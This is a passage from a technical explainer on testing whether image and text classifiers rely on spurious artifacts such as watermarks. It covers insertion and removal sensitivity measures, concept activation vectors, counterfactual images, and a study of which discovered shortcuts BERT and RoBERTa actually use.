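The reply is weaker than its title suggests, because the classifier learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew. This training gave it information about the artifact that the people looking at the heatmaps did not have. Someone with a single model and an unknown shortcut has no such training set. Still, the experiment suggests that an algorithm comparing many explanations could pick up signs that a person would miss, which is also the hope behind clustering.

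Some newer tests vary the strength of the shortcut instead of comparing two extremes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a small set of photographs of dogs, ships and cars, and then pasted it into photographs of ships. As the share of patched training images grew, so did the share of the most salient pixels that fell inside the patch. This is encouraging, but the patch was small, visible and present in every image examined, and the older heatmaps also worked best under those conditions.

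*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures the opposite effect. It trains classifiers with an injected shortcut that is available in 0 to 100% of cases, and checks whether the scores given to real concepts fall as the classifier gets worse on clean images. A method that passed would be scoring concepts by how much the classifier uses them. A test that only checks whether a map highlights the patch can't tell whether the classifier uses the patch or the patch is just visible in the image.

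Even if the maps are accurate, a cluster might have arisen by chance. Achara and colleagues point out that SpRAy provides no hypothesis test for a whole data set.

### Adding and removing the artifact

The most direct test of reliance is to add or remove only the artifact and measure the output. The check that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models is an insertion test. For an artifact that goes with class $c$, it estimates

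$$P\big(\text{answer after inserting} = c \;\big|\; \text{answer before} \neq c\big).$$

In the invented example, pasting the watermark into pictures of other animals switches all of the watermark model's answers to "horse" and none of the shape model's, so the watermark model scores 1 and the shape model scores 0.

Anders and colleagues define a more general measure that doesn't require the answer to flip. Let $X^-$ be a set of examples without the artifact and $a(x)$ a function that adds it to example $x$. The model's sensitivity is

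$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|} \sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(a(x)) - f(x) \rVert,$$

the average distance between the outputs with and without the artifact. If $X^+$ is a set of examples with the artifact and $r(x)$ removes it, the corresponding measure is

$$S_b = \frac{1}{|X^+|} \sum_{x \in X^+} \lVert f(r(x)) - f(x) \rVert.$$

For the watermarked horses, $S_b$ is 0.50 in the watermark model and 0.01 in the shape model. Anders and colleagues note that adding an artifact is often easier than removing it, because removing an opaque watermark requires guessing what was underneath.

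Both measures depend on how well the edit isolates the artifact. For watermarks, Anders and colleagues cut the mark out of an affected picture and blend it into clean ones. In their simplest model, the edit adds the difference between the average example with the artifact and the average example without it. If watermarked horses are usually jumping over hurdles and the others are not, this difference contains hurdles as well as the watermark, and $S$ is high for a model that uses only the hurdles. $S$ also doesn't show whether the artifact raises or lowers the probabilities. It is 0.3 whether the artifact raises every probability by 0.3 or raises half of them and lowers the other half by that amount.

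An edit can also make an image unlike those the network was trained on. Covering a watermark with a grey box, for example, adds a box that may never have appeared in training. Achara and colleagues had this problem when they masked parts of images. A good control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the image. If a grey box of the same size in an empty part of the sky lowers the horse probability just as much, the drop from covering the watermark isn't evidence that the network relies on it.

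The opposite error is to miss reliance because the model is too confident. Removing the watermark lowers the watermark model's score, measured before the logistic function, by 3.14. If the rest of the picture gave such strong evidence that the score started at 8, the same drop would lower the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.992. Measuring the score as well as the probability helps avoid this error.

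Redundant cues can hide a model's reliance on them. Suppose a website adds both a watermark and a grey border to its horse pictures, and a model assigns "horse" a probability of 0.95 if it finds either cue and 0.45 if it finds neither. Removing only one cue leaves the probability at 0.95, so someone who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both would reveal the reliance, as would adding one of them to a clean horse picture. With five possible cues, there are 31 combinations to remove, so it helps to test insertion as well as removal.

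### Concept activation vectors

Some artifacts, such as the age of a scanner, are hard to edit in the image. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, let us run the test on the network's internal activations instead. A linear classifier trained on examples with and without the artifact gives a direction $v$ that represents it, as in the procedure for finding images that a cluster misses.

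The user then checks whether moving the activations slightly along $v$ raises the output for a class. The usual score, TCAV, is the share of the class's images for which the output rises. Because the calculation includes the read-out, it can in principle distinguish a concept the model uses from one it only represents.

The TCAV score measures how often a small step along the concept direction $v$ raises the class score, but not by how much. If $v$ points along the watermark number $m$, a step raises the horse score in both invented models, by 3.14 per unit in the watermark model and 0.19 in the shape model. Both models get a perfect TCAV score of 1, so we need the size of the effect to tell them apart.

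A worse problem arises when $v$ mixes several features. If the set with the artifact contains watermarked horses and the set without it contains pictures of many subjects, the classifier can use horse shape to predict the watermark. It might learn the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, where the first number is for shape and the second for the watermark. The horse score then rises by 3.6 per unit along $v$ in the watermark model and by 3.0 in the shape model, so even the sizes of the increases are nearly the same.

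Removing such a direction is misleading too. Anders and colleagues replace the activations $h(x)$ with

$$h'(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,h(x) + vv^\top z,$$

where $z$ is the average activation of clean examples. This sets the amount of $v$ in each example to its clean average and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone. They describe it as a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$.

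In the invented example, a watermarked horse has activations (1, 1) and a clean horse has (1, 0). If we use the mixed direction and take clean horses as the reference, the watermarked horse moves to (0.52, 0.36), which removes nearly half of the shape activation and leaves about a third of the watermark activation. The horse probability falls to 0.52 in the watermark model and 0.63 in the shape model, whereas removing only the watermark would give 0.45 and 0.94. Fitting $v$ on horses with and without watermarks is safer, because shape then does not help the classifier. Even then, any other feature that tends to occur with the watermark can get into $v$.

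Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could detect reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and that it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It worked less well for the blurred background. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV gave similar results for models with and without the shortcut. TCAV can therefore be used to test for a shortcut suspected from a cluster, but it is unlikely to reveal one that nobody already suspects.

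### Counterfactual images and broken correlations

A counterfactual explainer, as Delzer and Bender describe it, looks for a minimal change to an example that flips the model's decision. If the smallest change that turns "horse" into "not horse" is removing a tag in the corner, the tag must have contributed to the decision. The method has an advantage over insertion and concept vectors because nobody has to name the tag beforehand.

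The generated image still needs checking. Many such methods use a generative model to keep the image realistic, and that model may have learned the same correlation as the classifier. It might then change the horse slightly whenever it removes the tag, and we would no longer know which change mattered. The smallest change is also only one way to change the classifier's prediction. If changing the legs is slightly easier, the explainer may never alter the tag, even if the classifier depends on it.

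We can avoid artificial images by using test data in which the artifact doesn't correlate with the class. If a model mistakes cows for horses more often when the image has a watermark, the watermark is a plausible reason. This comparison also measures how many errors the shortcut causes on natural examples, which is what users care about.

But the watermarked cows may differ from other cows in other ways. They might come from a website that mostly shows brown cows in paddocks, and these look more like horses. A model that never uses the watermark would then make the same errors. A second model, trained on data without the correlation, can serve as a control, as one did for the bird calls with wind.

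### How many discovered artifacts do models use?

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these stages on text. Their pipeline separates finding an artifact in the data from testing whether a model uses it, although it doesn't cluster activations. The separate test matters here because a flagged cluster doesn't establish that the model uses the artifact.

The main task was MNLI, in which a model decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The first steps did not involve a classifier. A language model read unlabelled examples and proposed 625 surface patterns, such as a negation word in the second sentence. Each pattern was written as a short program that can check any sentence pair. The pipeline then removed duplicates and kept ten patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

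The researchers then ran a broken-correlation test on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using examples where a pattern disagreed with the true label, such as pairs with a negation word but no contradiction. For all ten patterns, both models predicted the label associated with the pattern more often in these examples than when the pattern was absent.

Finally, one language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and another checked the result. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the right label. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant. The table includes the other data sets on which the researchers ran this test:

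| Data set | Patterns tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (logical relations) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 8 | 0 | not tested |

The share of discovered patterns that BERT used therefore ranged from none to all, depending on the task. On MNLI, RoBERTa appeared to use all ten patterns in the broken-correlation test, but the rewrites confirmed only six. BERT used three of the other four, so different models can learn different shortcuts even from the same data and task.

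The remaining pattern combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. It had the strongest correlation, with the odds of a contradiction ten times as high when it was present, yet neither model counted as using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee use. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some patterns that did count. It presumably failed the significance requirement, since it occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The three patterns that RoBERTa ignored are better examples, because their measured effects were below 3 points.

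The counts may also be too high. When an example contained several patterns, the rewrite normally removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper bound on what each pattern contributes. Three of the ten MNLI patterns are variants of word overlap between the two sentences. On CivilComments, the researchers repeated the test for BERT, removing one pattern at a time, and nine of the ten still passed.

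The zeros for sentiment have a different explanation, which is again that the cues are redundant. The patterns there were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and the rewrites had to preserve the meaning. If a rewrite turns "a terrible film" into "a dreadful film", the model can still use the negative word. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but a model that only counted positive and negative words would pass the same test.

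### Why an unflagged model may still have a shortcut

Conversely, a model can rely on an artifact that doesn't form a cluster. Suppose the watermark shifts one activation by 0.1, while the background shifts several others by 1 or more. K-means will group the pictures by background, and no cluster will correspond to the watermark. But if the read-out multiplies the small shift by 30, the watermark adds 3 to the horse score, which raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.94. Activation statistics can't reveal this, because they would be the same if the read-out multiplied the shift by zero.

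Using attribution maps instead would help if the maps were accurate, but SpRAy missed a coloured digit that its network had learned to use. It also often fails on small groups and complex features. Heatmaps and TCAV both failed to detect a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. An artifact that appears on every image of a class can't split that class into clusters.

The detector's error rates determine how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose 20% of models have a serious shortcut, and a detector flags 60% of those and 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 80 with a serious shortcut and 720 without one would go unflagged. An unflagged model would then have a 10% chance of having a serious shortcut, compared with 20% before the test. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for SpRAy or any other cluster method on a representative set of models.

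### Reliance on what?

Even a perfect test of reliance doesn't show that a model uses a shortcut. The shape model in the invented example may well rely on the horses' heads, which is how we want it to recognise horses. Adebayo and colleagues therefore let domain experts decide what is spurious.

Most of the patterns that the pipeline found in the toxicity experiment were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, which hardly anyone would want a moderation tool to treat as signs of abuse. It is less obvious that the pattern with the largest effect on BERT is an artifact. This was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list this pattern among the spurious features, but they treat words like "terrible" in film reviews as part of what a sentiment model should measure. A moderator could reasonably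 say the same about insults, since a comment may stop being toxic when they are removed.
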